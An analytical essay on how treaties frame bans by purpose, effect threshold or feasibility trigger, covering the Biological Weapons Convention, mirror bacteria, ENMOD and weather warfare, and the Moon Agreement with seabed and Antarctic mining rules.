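The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons by purpose but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments entrusted with the treaty's documents, ratified it in 1975. By then it had set up Biopreparat, an organization that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and, according to its former deputy head Ken Alibek, employed about 30,000 people. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases. The cover was plausible because a vaccine industry also needs fermenters, freeze-dryers and microbiologists.

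In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, and the dispute went unresolved for more than a decade. The convention allows a party to complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any action there. The truth came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, and in the same year President Yeltsin conceded that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia then agreed to American and British visits, but these had lapsed by the mid-1990s. The US government still holds that Russia has an offensive programme.

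A better definition would not have prevented this. The programme violated Article I on any reading, and the Soviet government knew it, which is why it falsely blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. But a purpose test makes lying easier, because the Soviet Union had to hide only its reason for having anthrax. Under a flat ban on possession, it would have had to hide the bacterium itself.

In September 1994 a special conference set up negotiations on a legally binding protocol that would add inspections to the convention. Dando and Whitby (2025), who took part from outside government, recount them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the nearly finished text, arguing that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. The talks stopped, and the parties did not seriously return to the subject for two decades.

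A working group created by the 2022 review conference has reopened the question of verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account by the observer Richard Guthrie, reports that delegates meeting in Geneva in August 2026 had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, including passages settled only informally. Verification was among the disputed parts, and the United States raised questions about the words "legally binding". The draft would set up another working group to discuss verification, so adopting it would lead to more talks, not directly to inspections. The group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, an Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead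 of the next review conference.

### Disputes over permitted purposes

The Soviet government lied about its purpose, but even governments that stated theirs more or less honestly have left people arguing over whether the treaties allowed it. On 4 September 2001, weeks after the United States had rejected the protocol, The New York Times disclosed several secret American projects. In one, the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs and tested it with a harmless substitute. In another, Pentagon staff had built a small germ factory in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, to find out whether terrorists could do the same without anyone noticing. The factory produced only harmless bacteria. The aim of a third project was to recreate a genetically altered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

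The anthrax strain is the easiest to defend, because testing a vaccine is a protective purpose and the work needed only a small quantity. The bomblet is much harder to defend, because the clause on weapons has no exception for protective purposes. Officials who defended the project said that the copy lacked a fuse and other parts and that nobody meant to use it, so it was not "designed" for hostile purposes. Others in the government thought it broke the treaty. Both positions are arguable, since Soviet engineers had designed the original for war and the Americans had copied it for study. The greater damage was probably to trust, because the United States had not mentioned the projects in the annual declarations that parties exchange to reassure one another. If another country's intelligence service had learned of a secret germ factory in Nevada, it could not have told it from one built to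 make weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar problem with policing. Its permitted purposes include "law enforcement including domestic riot control", which plainly covers tear gas. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid. It put the hostage-takers to sleep and killed more than 120 of the hostages. Russia considered this law enforcement. The ICRC and many governments argued that only riot control agents qualified, because otherwise the exception would let states develop and stock a whole class of incapacitating weapons. The parties did not settle the question until December 2021, when they decided by 85 votes to 10, with Russia among those opposed, that spraying such drugs was inconsistent with law enforcement.

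### Mirror bacteria

In all these cases, someone may have intended harm or was preparing to defend against someone who did. Mirror bacteria pose a different problem because the people most likely to make them would have good intentions.

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains only right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that immune systems, and the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check, might fail to recognize it. It could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment, and most antibiotics would not work. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should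 create such an organism unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real.

Nobody has made a mirror cell, and estimates of how long it could take range from about 10 to 30 years. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (October 2025), Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman wrote that they knew of no researchers trying to make one, though they thought $500 million to $1 billion might bring it closer. But in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (July 2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues reported that some laboratories had said they aimed to build a viable mirror cell.

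If a government made mirror bacteria as a weapon, Article I would apply without any new understanding, since it covers artificially created agents. Kalra and colleagues think this could happen if somebody believed that such a weapon was controllable. But suppose a company made the bacteria to produce long-lasting drugs, the main benefit that anyone has suggested. Article I would allow this, because the purpose is peaceful and the quantity might be a single dish. If the bacteria then escaped, the results could be as bad as an attack, even though the company had complied with the convention throughout. A ban based on purpose offers little protection when the danger does not depend on the purpose, as is the case with some fears about superintelligence.

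The parties have one way to reach the company. Article I bans types of agent with no peaceful justification, and a review conference could agree that self-replicating mirror organisms are such a type. WHO's assessment would support this, since WHO sees few foreseeable benefits from the organisms and expects chemical synthesis to supply enough mirror molecules for medicine. But one unwilling party could block the agreement, and some would object that a laboratory safety rule doesn't belong in a disarmament treaty. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will mirror organisms be formally addressed as a biosecurity concern* treats as open whether the convention's meetings, or those of several other bodies, will take up the subject by the end of 2030.

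Domestic rules can drop the purpose test altogether. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, denies federal money to research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven dangerous outcomes, if it could seriously harm society. The words "substantial risk" cover careless scientists as well as malicious ones. The policy is presented as a move from lists to a risk-based approach, but, much as with the chemical schedules, the general rule still needed a named example, and a footnote lists "creation of mirror organisms". The footnote is attached to an outcome about making an agent more harmful, which fits awkwardly because a mirror bacterium would not be a more harmful version of anything.

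The policy governs only federal funding, and its drafters concede that stopping the research everywhere in the country would take legislation. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, collects complaints about the policy's breadth. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of such work, said the rules could turn out either too loose or too strict. About half of the 40 projects that earlier orders had paused concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. As of September, no government had passed a law against mirror life, and scientists disagreed about whether to have one.

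Those who want a ban also have to decide how early it should begin. Kalra and colleagues argue that it must take effect before the first organism exists, because containing the organism may be impossible after the first successful experiment. The ban would therefore have to forbid an earlier step. One candidate, according to WHO, is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery cells use to build proteins. Making one would be a large step towards a mirror cell. But a mirror ribosome could also make useful drugs, and it cannot reproduce, so banning it would stop some harmless work to prevent something much worse. Scientists met in Manchester in September 2025 to discuss where to draw the line, and Cuéllar and colleagues wrote the following month that the red lines were "not yet clear".

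## Banning effects above a set size: the environmental modification convention

ENMOD, the 1977 environmental modification convention, forbids tampering with nature only when the purpose is hostile and the effects pass a certain size. Purpose also matters under the Biological Weapons Convention. The size limit came from the Pentagon, which wanted to keep a technique that American forces had already used.

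### Rain on the supply routes

The United States began testing a secret method of washing out the roads along which North Vietnam moved troops and supplies in October 1966, according to Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war*. Aircraft seeded clouds, mostly over Laos, with silver iodide particles, which water freezes onto, so that more of it falls as rain. President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, approved the full operation in early 1967, and it ran until 1972. The VVA Veteran, a magazine for Vietnam veterans, reports that the State Department agreed only provisionally and wanted the flights stopped if they became legally or politically controversial.

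It is unclear how well the seeding worked. Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster told senators in 1974 that watching truck traffic had confirmed "beyond any doubt" that rain hampered the enemy. Those observations are evidence that wet roads slow trucks, but they do not show how much of the rain came from the seeding. The legal scholar Joanna Jarose, who reinterprets the treaty from its negotiating record in *A Sleeping Giant*, calls the results negligible.

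After the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson exposed the flights, Senator Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island pressed for a treaty. In July 1973 the Senate voted 82 to 10 for his resolution, which came with a model text. The U.S. Senate's *Weather Modification* (1974), a record of Pell's hearings, reprints the model text. It banned any hostile modification of weather, climate, earthquakes or oceans, however small, along with research aimed at such weapons. It also called for a conference after five years to decide whether new technology required a new definition.

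Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor who testified in January 1974, thought the model both too broad and too narrow. It was too broad because it would have made it a crime to clear fog from the English Channel for the Normandy landings, if that had been possible. He also saw no reason to forbid an army from muddying the road soldiers take to the battlefield when it may lawfully bomb them. The model was too narrow because it would not have covered a country that ruined its neighbour's climate in peacetime while trying to improve its own. Taubenfeld wanted to ban large-scale or irreversible changes and allow small, temporary ones.

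### How the threshold got into the treaty

By then the Nixon administration was divided. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to ban every hostile use of environmental modification. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted to ban only techniques with "long-term, widespread, or especially severe effects", which would leave armies free to make rain and fog for tactical purposes.

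In August 1974, Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, asked officials what the Pentagon's version of the ban would prohibit. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting*, one official mentioned earthquakes and tidal waves and added that the United States lacked the technology for most such things. When another said that it covered actions with long-term applications, Kissinger replied, "that's all double-talk."

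Kissinger nevertheless recommended the Pentagon's version. In the *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* to President Ford, he conceded that it would ban "only theoretically possible techniques" and still allow what American forces had done in Southeast Asia. He did not think the military case for rainmaking was strong. His main argument was that a ban on large-scale effects would be easier to verify, since other governments could reasonably expect to notice them but might never detect a little hostile rain or fog. Ford approved the recommendation.

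The Soviet Union had meanwhile taken its own draft to the United Nations, which surprised the Americans. As Jarose recounts, it banned developing the techniques as well as using them, and its examples included burning vegetation, flooding land and destroying waterworks, all of which armies had done for centuries. American diplomats prepared a text to replace it, and on 21 August 1975 the two governments submitted identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva. The joint version included the Pentagon's threshold but left out the ban on development and the everyday examples. It is not clear why the Soviet side agreed.

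Guhin had warned Kissinger in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* that a threshold would be far harder to negotiate than a full ban. Other governments did object, as he had predicted, and the two sponsors had to make concessions throughout 1976, but the threshold stayed in the treaty. The General Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions.

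### The wording

Article I of the convention forbids parties to harm one another by environmental modification, for military or other hostile purposes, when the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The rule applies in both peace and war.

Article II defines the techniques as methods of changing the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". The word "deliberate" excludes side effects. The American delegate, Joseph Martin, explained in 1975 that bomb craters and air pollution from military vehicles are not environmental modification, because the bombs and vehicles are not used for the purpose of changing the environment.

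The numbers are in an understanding printed in the United Nations Treaty Series. Martin proposed them in April 1976 after several delegations asked what the adjectives meant.

- **Widespread:** an area "on the scale of several hundred square kilometres".
- **Long-lasting:** a period of months, or about a season.
- **Severe:** "serious or significant" harm to people, or to a country's economy, natural resources or other property, or disruption of them.

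Martin's definition of "severe" had required "very serious" disruption and damage, so the negotiators lowered that part of the threshold. Meeting any one of the three criteria is enough.

A second understanding lists effects that always count as large enough when a state produces them by hostile modification. They include earthquakes, tsunamis, changes in rainfall, climate or ocean currents, damage to the ozone layer, and "an upset in the ecological balance of a region". Somebody has to measure any other effect against the threshold. Sweden's delegate complained that such spectacular examples made the threshold look higher than it was. Many lawyers later concluded that the treaty covered only artificial disasters.

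Under Article III, the treaty may not hinder peaceful use of the same techniques.

A party that suspects a breach has two options under Article V. It can ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a committee of experts within a month. The committee gathers facts but may not vote on matters of substance, so it can summarize the views presented but cannot issue a verdict. The party can also complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Jarose's 2024 account implies that no party had yet made a formal complaint.

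### The same adjectives in another treaty

Three weeks after ENMOD opened for signature in May 1977, a separate conference adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which sets rules for fighting wars between states. Two of its articles protect the natural environment in nearly identical words.

| | ENMOD | Additional Protocol I (Articles 35 and 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Widespread, long-lasting **or** severe | Widespread, long-term **and** severe |
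| Duration | Months, or about a season | A decade or more |
| Conduct covered | Deliberate change to the environment as a means of harm | Any method of warfare, including its side effects |
| When a state breaks the rule | When the harm occurs | When it intends the damage or should expect it |
| Who or what is protected | Other parties to the treaty | The environment itself |

Additional Protocol I sets its damage threshold so high that, according to its negotiating records, the devastation of French battlefields in the First World War would have fallen below it.

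Suppose two neighbouring countries, each bound by both treaties, are at war. One of them seeds the clouds over a valley of 600 square kilometres for ten weeks, so that the roads flood and the other side's supply trucks cannot move. A quarter of the valley's harvest rots, but farmers plant again the next spring and the land recovers.

Under ENMOD this is a breach. The attacker changed the rainfall on purpose and for a hostile reason, the area is large enough, and the neighbour lost crops. The ten weeks probably satisfy "long-lasting" too, though the attacker would be in breach without them. Under the two environmental articles of Additional Protocol I, the same operation is lawful, because damage that heals within a year is nowhere near a decade. (Other rules, such as those protecting civilian food supplies, might still apply.)

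If the attacker had instead bombed an explosives factory, knowing that the spill would poison the soil and groundwater of the whole river basin for thirty years, ENMOD would not apply, because the poisoning would be a side effect of destroying the factory. Additional Protocol I would forbid the attack if the damage was also widespread and severe.

The treaty with the lower threshold is therefore not stricter overall. ENMOD catches smaller effects but far fewer kinds of conduct.

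### Four real cases

Operation Popeye ended before the treaty existed. Guhin had expected a threshold to preserve tactical rainmaking, but the understandings of 1976 probably restricted more than the Pentagon had intended. Popeye covered much more than a few hundred square kilometres and aimed to lengthen the rainy season year after year, and "changes in weather patterns" are on the list of effects that always count. An investigator would still have had to show that the seeding changed the rainfall, because without a real effect there was no breach, however hostile the purpose. Laos, the country beneath most of the flights, brought the treaty into force in October 1978 by depositing the twentieth ratification.

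Herbicides were the first test of whether "technique" covered only futuristic methods. American forces had sprayed them over large areas of Vietnamese forest, much as a farmer dusts crops. In 1976 the British delegate asked whether the draft covered herbicides, and Martin said it did if the effects were large enough. The 1992 review conference adopted his answer, declaring that hostile use of herbicides is a breach if it upsets a region's ecological balance and so causes widespread, long-lasting or severe effects.

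The parties could not agree on what followed from this. According to the Canadian delegate Peggy Mason, some held that the treaty covered herbicides as well as exotic technologies yet to be invented. Others thought it covered any deliberate method, however crude. Jarose sides with the second group, pointing out that herbicides got special mention only because a delegate had asked about them. Her reading is more consistent, though it fits poorly with a preamble about the danger of "new means of warfare".

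**The Kuwait oil fires** had prompted that conference. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in early 1991, and crews put out the last one in November. The fires lasted long enough to meet the treaty's threshold, but Iraq had signed ENMOD in 1977 without ratifying it, so it was not bound. Argentina called the destruction a clear example of what the treaty prohibits. Some scholars replied that Iraq would not have been in breach even as a party. They read the treaty as covering harm done by natural forces, such as an artificial flood, but not harm done to nature by burning oil.

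The Kakhovka dam in southern Ukraine collapsed in June 2023 while Russian forces controlled it. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the convention, and each blames the other. Jarose argues that if Russia destroyed the dam deliberately, it probably broke the treaty, because it used the flow of a river to do damage. She puts the affected area at 7,300 square kilometres, and even the roughly 600 that local officials reported under water would pass the threshold. The harder task would be to establish who breached the dam and why, and then to persuade governments that blowing up a dam is a "technique". The Soviet draft of 1974 would have settled that last question, because it named the destruction of water installations. Any complaint would go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

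Popeye is the only one of these four cases where the main difficulty is the size of the effect. In the other three, the argument is about Article II, the attacker's identity or intentions, or whether the treaty binds the state at all.

### Does a threshold license what lies below it?

Jozef Goldblat, a Polish diplomat and arms control scholar, objected from the start that techniques with more limited effects "have escaped proscription". He added that no rational army would cause the disasters on the official list, because they would be as likely to harm its own side as the enemy. He wanted to ban every technique of changing the environment for military purposes.

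A Dutch delegate, Mr van der Zee, had already answered the point about size in December 1976. He told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that he had looked for hostile acts the treaty would still allow and found only trivial ones, such as making or clearing fog and diverting a creek near a border. He said there was "really very little left", since any one of the adjectives is enough and the numbers are low.

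His answer is good, but it assumes the broad reading of "technique" that some parties rejected in 1992. It also shows how little armies had to give up under the treaty. In a 1974 study, the Department of Defense reported that it had only two weather modification programmes in operation, both for clearing fog. It had no militarily useful way of altering the oceans, the land or the upper atmosphere.

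A second objection is that a size threshold can judge a new technique only by the damage from its first use, since nobody can measure the area of a flood until the water has risen. The list of effects that always count partly answers this, because a government planning an artificial earthquake knows in advance that it would be in breach. But the treaty does not forbid it to develop the means. At the 1974 meeting, Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll defended leaving research alone because nobody could tell peaceful work from military work in this field. That is a fair point about cloud physics, but the freedom to develop the means matters less when the damage is a lost harvest than when it cannot be undone, as people fear with superintelligence.

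Kissinger's argument about verification is weaker than it looks, because a large effect is easy to see but its cause may not be. A drought across several provinces would be obvious from the ground, but its victims would still have to prove that somebody had caused it.

### Solar geoengineering and the state bans

Solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, is now the technology closest to what the negotiators imagined. The method scientists discuss most is spraying sulphur compounds into the stratosphere to imitate the haze from a large volcanic eruption. Nobody has done it on a scale that would change the climate.

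Such spraying would be a "technique" under Article II, and "changes in climate patterns" are on the list of effects that always count. If a government used it to cause drought in an enemy's farmland, ENMOD would forbid it. The more likely case is a government that sprays to cool its own overheated cities and accidentally weakens the monsoon in a neighbouring country. That would not be a hostile use, so Article I would not apply even if many people went hungry. Article III would even support the programme, since it protects peaceful use. The victims would have to rely on other international law, such as the general duty not to cause serious harm across borders. Taubenfeld described this gap in 1974, when he warned that a ban on weather weapons might lead people to believe that they had dealt with large-scale climate change as a whole.

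Tennessee banned weather modification in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025, partly because of a popular belief that the trails behind aircraft contain secret chemicals. The laws of Tennessee and Florida cover the release of substances into the air for the "express purpose" of affecting temperature, weather or sunlight. Unlike the convention, they require neither a hostile motive nor a minimum effect. In Florida a violation is a felony with a fine of up to $100,000.

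These laws use a purpose test with no threshold, so they cover very different acts from ENMOD. Make Sunsets, a small American company, sells "cooling credits" and releases balloons carrying sulphur dioxide. Its balloons have no measurable effect on the climate and no hostile purpose, so they are far outside ENMOD, but launching one in Florida would be a crime. Seeding clouds there to relieve a drought would also be a crime, though Utah and Idaho pay for it. A cargo ship in Florida's waters can emit far more sulphur than a balloon and brighten the clouds behind it without breaking the state's law, because its owner isn't burning the fuel to change the weather.

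ENMOD has changed little during this time. No state has joined since the State of Palestine did in December 2017. Activity around the treaty in 2026 was mainly commentary. The ICRC (2026) issued a fact sheet in May on the conditions for a breach, and its legal advisers defended the treaty the same year. Any party can still propose an amendment, which would bind the states that accept it once a majority of parties had done so. If enough parties requested a third review conference, it could also take up geoengineering without amending the text, as the 1992 conference did with herbicides.

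## Rules that begin when a technology becomes feasible: the Moon Agreement

In the Moon Agreement of 1979, the parties promised to negotiate rules for mining the Moon when it was about to become feasible. The agreement itself neither forbids mining nor sets rules for it. A feasibility trigger like this means drafters do not have to describe machines that nobody has built, because the eventual negotiators will be able to look at them. But somebody has to recognize when mining is about to become feasible and convene the negotiations, and the agreement is vague about both.

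### Article 11

Article 11 of the Moon Agreement (UN General Assembly resolution 34/68, 1979) makes the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". No state, company or person can own the surface, the ground beneath it or natural resources "in place", meaning those not yet removed. The trigger is in paragraph 5, where the parties undertake to establish an international regime to govern exploitation "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The regime should provide for orderly development and rational management, and share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that helped to explore the Moon. The same rules apply to every other body in the solar system except the Earth.

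The UN General Assembly had applied the phrase "common heritage" to the deep seabed in 1970, and by 1979 a conference on the law of the sea was using the idea as the basis for an elaborate system of international control. Some diplomats took the phrase to mean joint ownership. M.C.W. Pinto of Sri Lanka said that anyone who removed metal-rich nodules from the ocean floor would "take away my property".

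*The Moon Treaty* (1980), the record of two days of hearings by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, explains how the phrase came to be applied to the Moon. Argentina had suggested it, and the United States put it into the active negotiations in 1972. The Soviet Union resisted it for years and accepted it only in return for a clause stating that the idea "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement". The clause was supposed to keep out the meaning the phrase had for the seabed.

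### Who decides, and on what evidence

Article 11 assigns no one to decide when mining is about to become feasible. Article 18 comes closest to providing a procedure. Once the agreement has been in force for five years, the UN Secretary-General must call a review conference if a third of the parties request one and a majority agree. That conference must consider the promised regime and take account of technological developments.

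With 17 parties, six could make the request and nine could approve it. They could do this before anyone is close to mining, or still not have done it after mining has begun. Marboe (2019), in *Reviewing the Moon Agreement or Amending the Outer Space Treaty?*, suggested that the parties might be tempted by their small number. But any rules they wrote would bind only the states that accepted them, and none of the likely miners would be taking part.

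The word "feasible" is just as loose. Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, testified in July 1980 that extracting lunar materials was technologically feasible but too expensive, according to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980). If the word means technically possible, mining was feasible four years before the agreement entered into force, but if it means profitable, mining may still not be feasible. Roberts Owen, the State Department's legal adviser, guessed at the same hearings that mining would become feasible in 15 to 30 years, or between 1995 and 2010.

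Recent events are no easier to classify. In 2020 NASA signed contracts to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, in one case for a dollar. In 2025 the US Department of Energy agreed to buy three litres of helium-3, a rare gas used in very cold refrigerators, from a start-up that hopes to extract it from the Moon by 2029. A lawyer could argue that the helium-3 contract proves exploitation is about to become feasible, since a customer has agreed to pay. Another could answer that the company has not yet extracted anything from the Moon, and that a government order for three litres is weak evidence of a market.

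### Did the agreement impose a moratorium?

The agreement is also unclear about what a party may do before the regime exists. Article 6 allows parties to take samples and, during scientific work, to use lunar materials to support their missions, so a research base could melt ice for its own water. Selling rocket fuel made from that ice to a passing spacecraft would be exploitation, and no article expressly permits or forbids it in the interim. Article 11 requires only that all activities involving natural resources be compatible with the purposes of the future regime.

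Owen told the senators that there was no moratorium. American negotiators had rejected one repeatedly, and other governments had proposed one without success. The words "in place" implied that a miner could own whatever it dug up. The compatibility rule also implied that there was no moratorium, because it was meant to govern mining that began before the regime did. When mining was about to become feasible, a party would have to negotiate the regime in good faith, but it could reject the result and go on mining.

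Leigh Ratiner disagreed. He had been the principal American negotiator on seabed resources and was now counsel to the L5 Society, a group of about 3,500 people who wanted industry and settlements in space. Ratiner (1979), in *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*, quoted an American delegate's assurance that the draft placed no moratorium on "exploration" and allowed pilot operations. He took this to imply that full-scale mining would have to wait.

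His better argument was that a company would need to spend money for 15 or 20 years before it could mine anything, and no board would approve this if governments might then take another decade to agree on terms. Waiting to negotiate the terms until mining was "about to become feasible" would therefore keep private mining from ever reaching that point.

He also expected developing countries to demand the same terms for the Moon as in the draft law of the sea treaty, which limited production, forced companies to hand over technology and gave an international body its own mining enterprise.

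The State Department had the stronger legal case. Negotiators could have written a moratorium into the treaty, but those who tried had failed. The American Bar Association's section on international law agreed with the department, as did the legal scholar Carl Christol, who listed the claim that the treaty imposed a moratorium among several erroneous allegations against it. Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) later concluded that most of the criticism of the treaty, which was almost entirely about common heritage and property rights, was unjustified.

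Owen conceded more on the commercial point. The department had asked aerospace and mining companies for their views, and about half of those that replied thought the treaty would inhibit private mining. The rest could accept it if the United States recorded its own interpretation when it ratified. He added that investors would face uncertainty with or without the treaty.

Later events support him. The United States never joined, so its companies never had to worry about a regime under Article 11, and none of them has mined the Moon. The cost of getting there was evidently a much larger obstacle than the treaty. The meaning of common heritage was also less fixed than Ratiner thought, since governments dropped the production limits and compulsory technology transfer from the seabed rules in 1994. Still, Ratiner's argument about investors is a good reason for anyone drafting a trigger to state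 what happens after it is met.

### The campaign against ratification

The society won important support in Congress, according to Multinational Monitor (1980). The magazine also noted that Ratiner had represented the Kennecott copper company in the seabed talks. In October 1979 Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the two leading members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to the Secretary of State that the treaty could become a "practical moratorium on private investment". United Technologies, a large aerospace company, took out newspaper advertisements against "socializing the moon", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space*. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* reported that President Carter ordered a task force to look at the treaty again.

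No member of Congress had come out in favour of the Moon Agreement by March 1980, according to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Update* (1980). At the July hearings, Ratiner proposed that the United States refuse to sign until the UN's outer space committee had agreed on a protocol defining "common heritage". Asked whether the State Department could negotiate a good definition, he said no. Frosch described his attitude to the treaty as "massive indifference", though he preferred to wait until an activity was feasible before writing rules for it. The Carter administration left office without signing, and in March 1982 a society newsletter, now on the National Space Society's website, declared the danger over.

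The L5 Society took much of the credit, and it probably did delay a decision in Washington. But the Soviet Union never signed either, and France signed without ratifying, though neither government faced pressure from the society. States that expect to mine have little reason to promise in advance to share the proceeds on terms nobody has written.

### Forty years of waiting

No state that launches its own astronauts has joined the Moon Agreement. Article 18 put the question of a review on the General Assembly's agenda ten years after entry into force, and ESA's *Moon Agreement* lists the resulting resolution, from the 1994 session. Neither that resolution nor proposals for amendments, such as those the International Law Association discussed in 2002, changed the agreement. It scheduled only the ten-year review, so the parties would have to request any other.

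Governments that wanted mining meanwhile made their own rules. Owen had remarked in 1980 that Congress could pass a lunar version of its new seabed mining law to reassure investors. In 2015 Congress passed a similar law that lets American citizens own, use and sell resources they obtain in space. The law disclaims any sovereignty over celestial bodies, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States has joined, forbids national appropriation of them. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed their own laws.

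The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, extended this approach to other countries. They affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) reported 60 signatories in January 2026, and there were 78 by late October. Saudi Arabia signed in July 2022 and gave notice six months later that it was leaving the Moon Agreement. Many lawyers connected the two decisions. Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands belong to both the Accords and the Agreement, so the two are not strictly incompatible.

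A UN working group is now drafting principles for space resources, roughly the work Article 11 reserved for its conference, although nobody has declared that mining is about to become feasible. The first part of the United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) contains points on which delegations broadly agreed, such as peaceful use and freedom of access. The second part contains points they disagreed on, including rules for sharing benefits and a sentence on extraction that closely follows the Artemis wording. That sentence was still in dispute in October 2025, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).

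The group's chair is Steven Freeland, one of the three scholars who defended the Moon Agreement in 2010. He reported in April 2026 that the group aimed for consensus by 2027, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. A delegate at the same session described NASA's plans for a lasting presence on the Moon and said no further binding agreements were needed. Any principles the group agrees on will only be recommendations.

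### A trigger that somebody pulled: the seabed

The law of the sea treaty also treats the deep seabed as common heritage, but one government can trigger a deadline for finishing the mining rules. Under a 1994 agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining licence can ask the council of the International Seabed Authority to finish its mining regulations within two years. If the council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's mining plan.

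Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsored a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, invoked this two-year rule in mid-2021. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 with the regulations unfinished. No application was pending, so the council did not have to approve anything. Later that month it set a new target of 2025 and recorded its view that nobody should mine commercially until the rules were ready. Governments still disagree about whether "consider and provisionally approve" would oblige the council to approve a plan or would let it refuse.

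The council missed the 2025 target too. *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a statement from the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, counted more than 40 governments in favour of a moratorium, although the authority had issued 31 exploration contracts. The council delayed the rules again later in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

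By then, The Metals Company had found another route. The United States has never joined the law of the sea treaty, and its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets it license American companies to mine in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits, and the company's American subsidiary applied within days. By June 2026 a second firm had cleared an early regulatory hurdle (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). NOAA, the US ocean agency, then certified The Metals Company's exploration application. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

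On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on both its exploration licence and its commercial permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Mathlouthi's *The plume carries no flag* (2026) argues that duties to prevent pollution bind the United States as customary law even outside the treaty, partly because sediment clouds drift across licence boundaries. Those duties may limit how a company mines, but they do not give the Seabed Authority control over whether it mines.

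### Antarctica: a ban that needs no trigger

The states that run the Antarctic Treaty started with a plan much like the Moon Agreement's. In 1977 they agreed to refrain from mining while they negotiated rules, and by 1988 they had a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Australia and France refused to ratify it the following year, and it never entered into force. In 1991 the treaty states adopted a protocol that prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research.

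Under this ban nobody has to judge whether Antarctic mining is feasible. The ban does not expire in 2048, though people often say it does. Until then, the treaty's decision-making states can change it only by unanimous agreement. From 2048, any of those states can ask for a review conference, but the ban stays in place until a binding set of rules on mining takes effect.

The Antarctic mining ban has held since it took effect in 1998, but it has faced little pressure because the ice makes mining extremely expensive. Russian survey ships have mapped possible oil and gas deposits off Antarctica, and Russia calls the work science. The surveys' legality depends on their purpose, so the parties now argue about motive instead of feasibility.

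| | Moon Agreement | Seabed two-year rule | Antarctic mining ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start the process | A third of the parties, if a majority agrees | One state whose company intends to apply | Nobody needs to; any decision-making state can seek a review from 2048 |
| Event | Mining is "about to become feasible" | A formal request | None |
| If talks fail | Disputed | The council must still consider a pending application | The ban continues |
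| Position in December 2026 | No conference called | Regulations more than three years late | In force |

### What a workable trigger needs

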